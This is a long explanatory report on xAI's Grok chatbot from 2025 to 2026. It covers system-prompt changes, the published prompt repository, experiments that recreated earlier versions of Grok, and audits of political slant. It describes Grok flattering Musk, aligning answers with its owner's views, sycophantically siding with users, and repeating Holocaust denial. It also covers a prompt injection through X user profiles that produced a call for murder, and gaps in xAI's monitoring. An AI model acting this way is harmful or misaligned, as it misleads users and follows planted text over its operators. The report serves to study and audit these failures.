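This is nearly the explanation that Willison had published four days earlier. xAI's staff could presumably read the full reasoning text, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another outsider's would be, although they published neither that text nor any figures. Their account also matches the summary of Willison's run, in which a statement that Grok had no personal opinions came just before its search for Musk's. But xAI described only the steps the model took, not why lacking an opinion would lead it to align itself with the company. The comment of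 13 July suggests that at least some developers thought the cause lay in the model, since otherwise the model would not have needed fixing.

xAI's immediate fix was to add an instruction to the prompts that Grok must base its answers on its own "independent analysis" and not on beliefs that Musk, xAI or an earlier Grok had expressed. If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned view.

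To fix the surname fault, xAI told Grok 4 not to trust other people's pages about its identity, behaviour or preferences, but to "represent the identity you already know" and avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked". *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt on another site, already contains most of this text, so xAI had apparently begun the fix two days before announcing it. The copy also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format when the question is political and subjective, which would cover "one word answer only".

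xAI made these changes in separate updates, and the line about independent analysis may not have gone into every product's prompt. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett took from xAI's GitHub collection for their experiment includes the passages on identity and forced formats, as well as an order to reject any vulgar earlier output by Grok that turns up in a search. It doesn't include the line about independent analysis. The instruction not to search when a question concerns Grok's preferences could have stopped the lookups by itself, since "who do you support" is such a question.

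Users can reasonably ask Grok to look up news reports about its own behaviour, but xAI's fix told the model to avoid that search. It is also unclear what identity Grok "already knows". The line can work only if training has given the model a stable identity, and the surname answers suggest that it hadn't. Any independent analysis Grok makes of its opinions would still depend on its training. If that training had biased Grok towards Musk's views, telling it not to look them up would remove the visible searches but not the bias.

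### After the fix

According to the current headline of The Decoder's article, xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of this claim. A few answers without a lookup would not be enough to confirm it. If Grok 4 still looked up Musk's views in one run out of ten, someone who asked the question five times would have a 59% chance of never seeing it happen. It would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

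Of two later audits, *Corporate Loyalty* measured how xAI's models discuss news about the company, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how Grok responds to people with different politics. Neither counted how often Grok searched for Musk's posts. The second audit found that in conversations about abortion in February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. In July, Grok 4.3 took a position in response to the first test question with 34% of the strongly liberal users. The audit found that the overall change in Grok's behaviour between releases matched Musk's public statements, but it couldn't establish the cause. Grok's flattery of Musk in November 2025 was a different fault from searching for his opinions.

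Finke and Casper's collection of news stories included a blog post about the lookups. They asked Grok 4.3 how a user should change their dealings with xAI in response, and told the model to take one reasonable position without hedging. Grok recommended no change. It called the affair "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected, acknowledged and fixed, and credited the company for its speed and transparency. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable. Grok was wrong that xAI had detected the behaviour, which users had found and published days before the company's statement.

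## The published system prompts and what outsiders learned from them

In May, after Grok's "white genocide" replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and the first files were there by 16 May. As a result, anyone could read the company's later fix for the Musk searches. xAI also promised to review changes to the prompt and to monitor Grok around the clock, but outsiders can check only whether it publishes the prompts.

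### The repository

The public collection, called grok-prompts, has separate files for different products. The Chinese guide *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) copied the first batch, which covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research mode, the reply bot, and the "Grok Explain" feature on X. According to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, xAI had added the Grok 4 prompt by November, along with a set of prefixes that the company inserts when customers use its models through the developer interface.

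GitHub keeps every version that xAI uploads. Each upload creates a dated record, called a commit, that shows which lines the company added or deleted. Readers can therefore still look up the text that was public on 7 July 2025.

The files are templates, though, with conditions written in code. The Grok 3 template, for example, adds the sentence about searching the web only if a setting called "disable_search" is off. xAI's software fills in these settings before the model reads anything, so two users can get different instructions from the same file. The file doesn't show which settings each user had.

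xAI's staff uploaded new versions by hand. In July 2025 Willison called this process "clearly not adequate" and urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use. There is no sign that xAI did. Its GitHub page in late October showed no update to the prompts since 2 September. The next came on 18 November, and it was still the latest when xAI updated three of its other collections on 10 September 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive".

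In those ten months the company released several new versions of Grok. The latest came out on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI is very unlikely to have run them all on the November 2025 prompts, since the Grok 4 prompt starts by identifying the model as Grok 4. For newer text, the public depends on leaks again, as it did in February 2025. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts from several companies, lists one for Grok 4.2 with several personalities.

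When the published prompt is out of date, even simple questions about Grok are hard to answer. In July 2025 the published Grok 4 prompt allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a particular format if the question was political and subjective. Early in 2026 Fox News described a social media post that compared four chatbots' answers to a yes-or-no question about whether Trump was right to authorise an attack on Iran. Grok answered "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and the other two answered that the matter was too nuanced for either. xAI may have deleted the line about formats by then, which a current file would show, or Grok may not have used the permission.

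### What other companies publish

xAI published more of its system prompts in 2025 than almost any competitor. Anthropic has released the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. Willison quotes one change from 19 November 2025, which lets Claude insist on kindness from an insulting user instead of apologising. The published prompts don't apply to Anthropic's developer interface and leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese companies.

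*Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that other AI companies should publish their system prompts too and that governments should consider requiring it. The group writes that a rule in any one large market would be enough, because it would force the companies to be transparent everywhere. It considered the February instruction about Musk and Trump potentially more sinister than the South Africa replies. This is a good argument for publication, because users will notice a chatbot that brings up farm murders under a photograph of a puppy but can't easily notice when one leaves out sources.

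### Reading the changes

The July scandal was the first serious test of the repository. The Verge could date the "politically incorrect" line to the minute, and Hansen could compare the new wording with May's. NBC News pointed to the new lines as a clue to Grok's behaviour, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Users could also see xAI remove the "politically incorrect" line and later restore it.

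Readers can also use the files to check press reports about Grok. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) says that in one July update xAI told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett copied from the repository has no such instruction. The claim may be a garbled account of Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

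### The New York Times experiment

In September 2025 the New York Times used the old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok. Customers of the developer interface can write their own system prompt, so the reporters asked the same questions under xAI's prompts from different dates. The Decoder reports that they repeatedly asked 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and analysed thousands of answers.

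Asking the same model the same questions and changing only the system prompt is a better design than collecting old replies from X, because any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. Replies on X also differ in their threads, search results and question wording.

The newspaper found that by 11 July Grok's answers had shifted to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third. Most of the leftward shifts were on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts.

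The totals alone are weak evidence of a general move to the right. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If 35 answers had each moved left or right at random, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. The pattern by subject is more convincing, since random movement would not shift economic answers one way and social answers the other. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* adds that the gap between subjects had grown.

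heise online also reports a sharp move to the left just after the antisemitic posts, which xAI reversed within days. One pair of answers illustrates the reversal. On 8 July Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, when xAI had told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the recreated Grok with the 16 May prompt replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it named the left. But in mid-June, when the May prompt was apparently still in use, the reply bot had told a user on X that right-wing violence was more common and more deadly. The recreated Grok therefore didn't behave quite like the one people were using. The user's wording, the search results or chance could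 each explain the difference.

A user on X asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response". According to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), he promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a subject he often raises. A change made overnight is more likely to come from editing the prompt than from retraining the model.

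The reporters also put the 41 questions to what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though eWeek notes that studies usually find those two to be left of center. This version may not have been entirely without instructions, since xAI inserts prefixes for developers.

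Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a study that seems to contradict the newspaper's. Its author, with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, had Americans judge the political slant of answers from the major models available by late summer 2025, and the participants rated Grok the most left-wing. Both results can be true, because the newspaper measured how Grok's answers moved as the prompt changed, and a chatbot can move right and still be left of its competitors. People who read a full answer may also respond to its tone, which a survey question doesn't capture. Brookings, which has also given chatbots political questionnaires, calls such tests an "imperfect proxy" for political leaning.

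The experiment could only measure the effects of instructions the reporters had. It could not recreate text that xAI had not published, the version of the model running on X on a given day, or the posts the search software chose. It also could not establish a motive. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices, and Musk's promises to fix particular answers are better evidence for that than the test scores.

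Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the newspaper that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticised Musk and his positions every day.

### What the files leave out

On 8 July the repository did not include the appended instructions, so people looking for the cause of the posts suspected the "politically incorrect" line, which it did include. An incomplete file can be worse than none, because people focus on what it contains.

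The published prompts also seem to leave out some products. The Future of Life Institute's list of them doesn't include prompts for the characters on the Grok website, such as the conspiracy theorist. The public learned of those characters' instructions because the website was exposing them, as 404 Media reported.

Much of what shapes Grok's answers isn't in any prompt. xAI can instruct Grok to consult sources from all sides, but the search software determines which posts it reads. The company has published the algorithm for X's "For You" feed, but that doesn't reveal how Grok's searches rank results. A filter that blocks replies before publication also works outside the prompt.

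Grok's training is even harder to inspect than its prompts. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gave xAI no credit in its *xAI Transparency Report* for disclosing which of the company's services supply the most user data for training. When a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and was the only "non-woke" AI, outsiders had no current prompt or account of the training to check the claim against.

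Another xAI product had a similar gap between public text and behaviour. In July 2026 researchers found that Grok Build, the company's programming assistant, was copying users' entire codebases to xAI's storage. Musk promised to delete the data, and the company then published the program's code. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build* (2026) reports that the published code still contained the upload feature, though disabled, and that a setting on xAI's servers had stopped the uploads. Outsiders can't tell from the published code whether that setting still blocks them.

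The same release included the assistant's prompts. xAI doesn't tell the main assistant to keep its prompt secret, but it does tell the subsidiary agents, which carry out parts of a job, not to reveal their instructions to users. In February 2025 Babuschkin had written that xAI did not protect its prompts because users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

### Testing whether a published prompt is in use

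The simplest way to check the published file is to get the live chatbot to print its instructions and compare the two. If several people get the same text using different requests, it is probably genuine. If someone had done this with the reply bot on the morning of 8 July, the appended lines might have become public four days earlier. But a copy can be incomplete, and a company can block the attempt. Grok 4 Heavy appeared to refuse, though Willison later added that a display fault might explain this.

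A statistical test does not require the model to reveal its prompt. Levin and colleagues designed one, called Prompt Detective, to detect whether someone was using another company's prompt without permission, and Kröger and Barkett adapted it to look for ideological steering. To apply it to Grok, a tester would run the same model through the developer interface with the published prompt, then ask this reference copy and the live chatbot the same set of open-ended questions, repeating each question many times.

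Software would compare the average meaning of the two sets of answers, then repeatedly shuffle the answers between the sets and compare again, as in the Grok 4 experiment. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled pairs differed as much as the original pair, the tester would conclude that the prompts were different.

Kröger and Barkett tried the easier task of detecting a change in one chatbot over time. They got a perfect score on Grok 4, but they made the same change all 37 times, a rewrite that favoured conservative Christian views, so the score is less impressive than it sounds. They used more varied prompts with two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, they told the models to sympathise with a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, then asked only general questions about topics such as economic inequality. Across all their experiments, the test caught 444 of 454 changes and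 raised five false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs. They could not try it on the South Africa instruction because xAI never released the text.

The main difficulty in testing Grok on X is building a fair reference copy. The reply bot reads threads and search results, which the copy would lack, and it may run a slightly different model. Any of these differences could trigger the test even if the published prompt were exactly right. Even a spelling mistake in a prompt can be enough. Kröger and Barkett therefore suggest a second step to determine whether the answers have shifted politically.

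A negative result is also hard to interpret, because a test can detect a hidden instruction only if it includes questions whose answers the instruction affects. The May instruction would have shown up in answers about almost anything, but the February one applied to questions about who spreads misinformation, so a tester who asked about taxes and abortion would have missed it.

At the 5% threshold, someone who tested an unchanged chatbot every day for a year should expect about 18 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces that number but makes small changes harder to detect.

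Regular monitoring is feasible on a large scale. MIT researchers studied 16 million chatbot answers about elections (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Chara Podimata, wanted such surveys at every American election, partly to learn how models adjust their answers to different users. Such surveys can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, but not whether the company altered the prompt, the model or the search software.

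Checking whether the published prompt matches the one Grok uses requires access to xAI's servers. An auditor could save the full input to the model for a random sample of replies and compare it with the public file. Every sample taken from the reply bot after 11 p.m. on 7 July would have included the appended instructions.

### Review and monitoring

xAI's second promise in May was that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. It may have kept this promise to the letter. Nobody at the company disowned the lines of 6 July, so they presumably passed whatever review existed. Review can prevent one employee from acting alone, as in February and May, but it is no protection against an instruction that the company's leadership wants.

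The 7 July update got around the promise in another way, by adding instructions without changing the prompt file. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update or, if so, whether the reviewer knew it would add instructions. A rule that covers only edits to the prompt file will miss this kind of fault. A better rule would require testing the complete text sent to the model whenever the software that assembles it changes.

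xAI's third promise was to have a team watch Grok's answers day and night for problems that automated systems missed. In July, xAI made no public response to the weekend's replies about Jewish executives, and on Tuesday it left the bot running for more than three hours after noticing the problem. It did not say whether its own team found the bad replies or learned of them from users.

People could not have read everything Grok posted in those 16 hours. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured in the autumn, it would have posted about 208,000 replies, which would take one person 578 hours to read at ten seconds each. A monitoring team therefore has to rely on software to choose what it reads. Even a very simple program that flagged sudden increases in unusual phrases should have caught the neo-Nazi trope that, by the legislators' count, Grok repeated more than 100 times in an hour.

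xAI announced more monitoring on 12 July. In its statement of 15 July about Grok 4, which MediaPost quotes, the company said that it had "spotted a couple of issues", though users had publicised both of them first. It also said that it was "actively monitoring" Grok, but not how many people were doing this, what they looked for or how quickly they could stop the bot.

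## November 2025 to December 2026: later episodes and audits

Grok kept producing objectionable posts on X after xAI's repairs of July 2025, though no later outbreak of extremist posts as large as that of 8 July seems to have come to light. By August 2026, the reply bot had ranked Musk above famous athletes and scientists, repeated a standard Holocaust-denial argument and called for Musk's murder. Researchers had also begun to measure Grok's political leanings with large samples, mostly in products other than the reply bot.

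### Praise for Musk

On 20 November 2025, three days after xAI released Grok 4.1, users noticed that the bot had started to praise Musk extravagantly, sometimes in answer to unrelated questions. When they asked it to compare him with famous people, it usually ranked him higher. Grok wrote that he "edges out" the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness", could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match and rivalled Leonardo da Vinci and Isaac Newton in intelligence. Users then asked sillier questions, and Grok answered that Musk would have run a communist state better than Lenin or Mao and would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus.

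Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave. He had also put much of the blame on users in July. The explanation fits the insincere question about the resurrection. It fits the comparison with LeBron James less well, and it doesn't explain why Musk kept winning. A tester could have checked it by putting another businessman's name into the same questions. If Grok had praised him just as lavishly, the wording would have been the main cause, but if only Musk got such praise, the cause must have been in the model, its instructions or the material it retrieved.

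A tendency to please users may have contributed to Grok 4.1's praise of Musk. Gizmodo's first impression was that the model was more eager to please than earlier versions, and xAI had refined it using comparisons of its answers on live traffic. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their preferences learn to agree with users' stated beliefs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* discusses this tendency, known as sycophancy. Sycophancy could explain why the praise was so extravagant, but not why it went to Musk, because a user who asks whether Musk or Newton is more intelligent hasn't stated a belief.

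xAI had updated its published prompts on 18 November, so the model and its instructions both changed that week. Testing Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 under the old and new prompts might have separated the two causes, but xAI has since discontinued both models. Many of the replies are gone too. The company doesn't seem to have published a technical explanation like those of July.

The July fix for Grok's searches for Musk's opinions would not have prevented any of this, because a model can rank Musk above Tyson as a boxer without looking up those opinions.

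### The Auschwitz post and the French investigation

On Monday 17 November, the day of the Grok 4.1 release, the reply bot wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to that purpose, not to mass executions. The Nazis used Zyklon B, a pesticide, both to kill lice in clothing and to murder people, and Holocaust deniers cite the delousing to explain away the murders. More than a million people died at the camp. *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that Grok's French posts also listed Jewish public figures.

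Grok wrote the Auschwitz reply in a thread where such claims were likely to appear. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) says someone had asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. According to another source, a convicted Holocaust denier had written the post. In the newspaper's translation, Grok's reply says the plans of the crematoria "do indeed show" disinfection facilities, which sounds like agreement with something already in the conversation. If so, the reply resembles the July posts more than Grok's May 2025 answer about the Holocaust death toll, which followed a plain question. In July, xAI had deleted the instruction to reflect a post's tone, but a model can agree with what it has just read without that instruction.

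The language may also have mattered. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. Grok's training against Holocaust denial could also be weaker in French than in English. Testing this would require running the same thread many times in both languages.

The post was still online on Wednesday evening and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. That is about 50,000 times the median view count for Grok's replies in Mei and colleagues' autumn sample. Many of the views probably came from people sharing the post in protest, but a monitoring team should be able to find a reply that spreads this far easily. PBS reported that Grok later reversed itself in other posts.

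Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and on 19 November the Paris prosecutor's office added Grok's comments to an existing investigation of X. A French lawmaker had complained that biased algorithms on X had probably distorted an automated data processing system. In a statement quoted in the European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*, the prosecutor's office said that investigators would also analyse how the AI worked. If xAI hands over the full context of the reply, this analysis could show whether the model was following an instruction, copying a search result or agreeing with the thread.

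Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. By then the case had expanded to cover the sexualised images of real people, including children, that Vergnolle (2026) describes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor's office announced on 7 May that investigating judges would take over. The office asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, xAI, its holding company and X under formal investigation. In French law, formal investigation means that judges have found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is not a conviction and need not lead to a trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would place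 them under formal investigation.

Musk had dismissed the original accusations in July 2025 as a "politically motivated criminal investigation". Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* on 28 August 2026 that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be formally investigated. No decision by the judges seems to have become public since.

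### Text in user profiles

In August 2026 Grok posted an accusation on X that Musk had committed a sexual crime, followed by a call for someone to kill him that year. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a Futurism article, reports that users caused the posts by putting the claims in their profiles. Grok's output described the incident as a prompt injection and the accusation as lacking evidence. That explanation is only generated text, but it matches Futurism's.

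X users write their own profiles. If the bot's software adds the asker's profile to the context, a user can put an instruction there and tag Grok with a harmless question, and the model may follow the instruction. How these users worded their instructions is unclear. The Grok app had been able to examine user profiles since at least April 2025, so xAI had plenty of time to consider what people might write in them.

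The fault had the same basic cause as the South Africa replies of May 2025: a sentence in Grok's context controlled its answer to an unrelated question. In May, according to xAI, the sentence was in the company's own prompt, which only its staff could edit. This time it was in an X profile, and anyone with an account can edit their own. A screenshot of the thread wouldn't show the planted text, so other readers would have thought that Grok had accused Musk unprompted.

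Training a model to treat profiles as information about a user, never as instructions, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Checking the finished reply adds a second defence that works wherever the instruction came from. In July 2025 the Grok account had announced action to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. A call to kill a named person should be among the easier things for such a check to catch.

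### Two answers in one thread

On 8 November 2026, Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reports that Grok rated it "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes", quoted posts in which the account praised Nazis and claimed a racial hierarchy, and added that Musk had replied to it and shared its posts several times before.

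Some readers took the second answer as a sign that Grok was independent of its owner. The answer does show that Musk's interests did not control everything Grok wrote, as did its correction of his post about the white crosses in May 2025. But each answer also gave the person asking roughly what they seemed to want. Landymore considered the meme racist propaganda. A meme with accurate figures can still mislead through what it leaves out, so a bot that checks it claim by claim can end up endorsing it. The question about the account was easier because the account's posts were available to read.

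### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

The September 2026 audit *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested how Grok usually treats people with different politics, which single replies can't show. It used 7,500 scripted conversations across six companies' models and five topics, with 50 for each combination of model, topic and type of user. In most of them, the user chatted about the topic and revealed a political leaning before asking a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" The user then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two of the six models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored all the answers from 0 to 10 (on abortion, from a total ban to no legal restrictions) and counted an answer that took no side as a refusal. The main results held when either model's scores were used alone.

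The audit compared Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, with conversations saved from Grok 3 in February. Both versions often refused to take a side. When Grok 3 took one, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones. It no longer moved towards strongly liberal users, and its answers to them averaged 4.7 at first and 3.9 by the second time they pressed it.

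If refusals count as 5, the neutral midpoint, the two versions have almost the same overall average (5.10 and 4.72), so the average alone does not show the change.

The audit tested both versions through the developer interface, so xAI's instructions for the app and the reply bot probably didn't affect the result. A change in training is therefore the most likely explanation, although xAI can add short prefixes to developers' requests. In the New York Times experiment of 2025, the shift to the right came from the prompt. By mid-2026, some of that slant may have been in the model itself. But the two experiments used different questions, and xAI released several versions between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, so it isn't clear when the change occurred.

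The abortion result also has limits. In the main analysis, Grok 4.3 took a position in only 122 answers, and a single language model scored the comparison between versions. The tendency to side with the user held after one standard correction for selective answering, but not in a worst-case test that gave every refusal the score least favorable to the finding.

Grok 4.3 also adapted its answers to users on climate change, where the science is well established. On a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, its answers scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. For four of the other models, scores differed by less than 0.2 points between the most sceptical and the most accepting users. Pressing Grok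 for a direct answer moved its score back towards the consensus by 0.85 points each time.

Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism in all 50 conversations and scored a perfect 10, even with a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. This is the audit's most relevant result for the events of 2025, but it offers limited reassurance. At the 95% confidence level, 50 conversations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The audit's questions were also directly about Nazism, whereas the "Cindy Steinberg" replies of July 2025 had started with a question that had nothing to do with it. A model could pass the direct test and still fail on a question like that one.

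### Grokipedia

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Two studies from 2026 compared the two encyclopedias' articles about politicians, and both found that a politician's ideology made more difference to the article in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. Four language models, including Grok 4, rated each article on a scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those whose parties supported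 gay rights, while Wikipedia's slightly favoured the latter. The politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 6% for Wikipedia's.

Even Grok 4 rated Grokipedia as the more biased of the two, though by a smaller margin than any other model did. That makes it harder to attribute the result to rival companies' models. But all four models gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judgements.

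*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians in February and November 2026. A classifier estimated from each sentence whether its author supported conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia says that the Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supported conservatives was almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. In February, Grokipedia's biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

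Koch and Posztos then compared the biographies with a standard measure of ideology based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. If x is a politician's score, Grokipedia's biography differs from Wikipedia's by roughly 0.067 + 0.227x, where positive numbers mean a more conservative text. Politicians who score below about −0.3 therefore get a more liberal biography than on Wikipedia, and those who score above it get a more conservative one. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the ideological gap between politicians' biographies and doesn't favour a party. Their formula also implies that a politician at the exact centre gets a more conservative biography than on Wikipedia.

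The researchers found no sign that Grokipedia favored the Republican candidates Musk was funding over other Republicans. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Koch and Posztos suggest one possible explanation, that the model writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. This would resemble the reply bot's tendency to adopt the tone of whoever it is answering. It would also explain why Grokipedia was generally the more flattering encyclopedia in the other study, but not why it was harsher on socially liberal politicians. The classifier may contribute to this disagreement between the studies. It can't reliably distinguish a text that supports a liberal position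 from one that merely describes it, so a biography can be rated more liberal without being kinder to its subject.

Grokipedia's slant is a milder problem than a bot that praises Hitler, but its articles last longer than a reply on X, and other AI systems reuse them. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count that Koch and Posztos cite. They also note that xAI stopped reviewing readers' proposed corrections around April.

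### Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4.7, its current model, on 21 September 2026. The abortion audit had finished testing by then, and Vlahos and colleagues had collected their articles in March. Koch and Posztos took their second sample of Grokipedia in November, but many of the articles probably came from older versions. The exchange about the slavery meme took place seven weeks after the release, though the reply bot may not have been running on the newest model.

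Grok 4.3's good behaviour and its conservative lean on abortion may not carry over to Grok 4.7. Anyone with access to the developer interface could check both by repeating the audit's scripted conversations. Testing the reply bot is harder because it answers in public. A researcher would have to post hundreds of provocative threads on X, and both the threads and the bot's replies could turn up in Grok's later searches.

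## How governments and customers responded

No regulator is known to have fined xAI for Grok's South Africa replies of May 2025 or its antisemitic posts of July. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, the European Commission asked questions, and one American agency put off a planned purchase. But six days after Grok praised Hitler, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

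### Turkey

On 9 July 2025 the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked about 50 of Grok's posts, and the city's prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The prosecutors were investigating insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, which can bring up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The court instead cited national security and public order, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law, permits blocking on those grounds.

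Blocking a post is much easier than prosecuting someone for it, because a judge needs only the post's address. To convict someone of an insult, prosecutors would need a human defendant, perhaps a user who had asked for the abuse or an xAI employee. No charges over Grok's posts seem to have become public.

The order did not ban Grok, although some headlines suggested it did. Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said the country had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary. X removed some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey.

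In September another court ordered a block on the whole @grok account. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns* reports that internet providers had received the order but that people in Turkey could still open the account on 12 September. Providers can't easily block one account on an encrypted site without blocking the whole site, so the order depended on X, which had not enforced it by then and probably never did. A later order, described in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*, covered individual posts, which would have been unnecessary if X had hidden the account.

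Turkish courts have also blocked Grok posts for reasons other than vulgar abuse. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* describes an order against coverage of alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister, his wife and a company she co-owns. Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reports that the authorities issued nearly 5,000 orders blocking X accounts, including those of journalists, between September and November 2026. Turkey was the first country to censor Grok, but it used a law it already used against people, and its courts didn't have to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's words.

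### Poland's complaint and the European Commission

Also on 9 July, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his claim that the harm had arisen not "by accident, but by design". He cited the published instruction about politically incorrect claims as evidence. He had also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

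Gawkowski didn't need to prove intent. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. A company can break these rules through a careless software update as well as through a deliberate policy. Fines can reach 6% of annual global revenue (Euronews, 2025).

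The European Commission said it took Grok's antisemitic posts seriously and called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting on 15 July, Kolodny reported the day before the meeting in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*. On 19 September, the Commission sent X written questions about Grok, including some about the posts. In November, after Grok had repeated a Holocaust-denial argument in French, a Commission spokesman called its output "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). In January 2026, X sent answers to questions prompted by Holocaust denial, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*.

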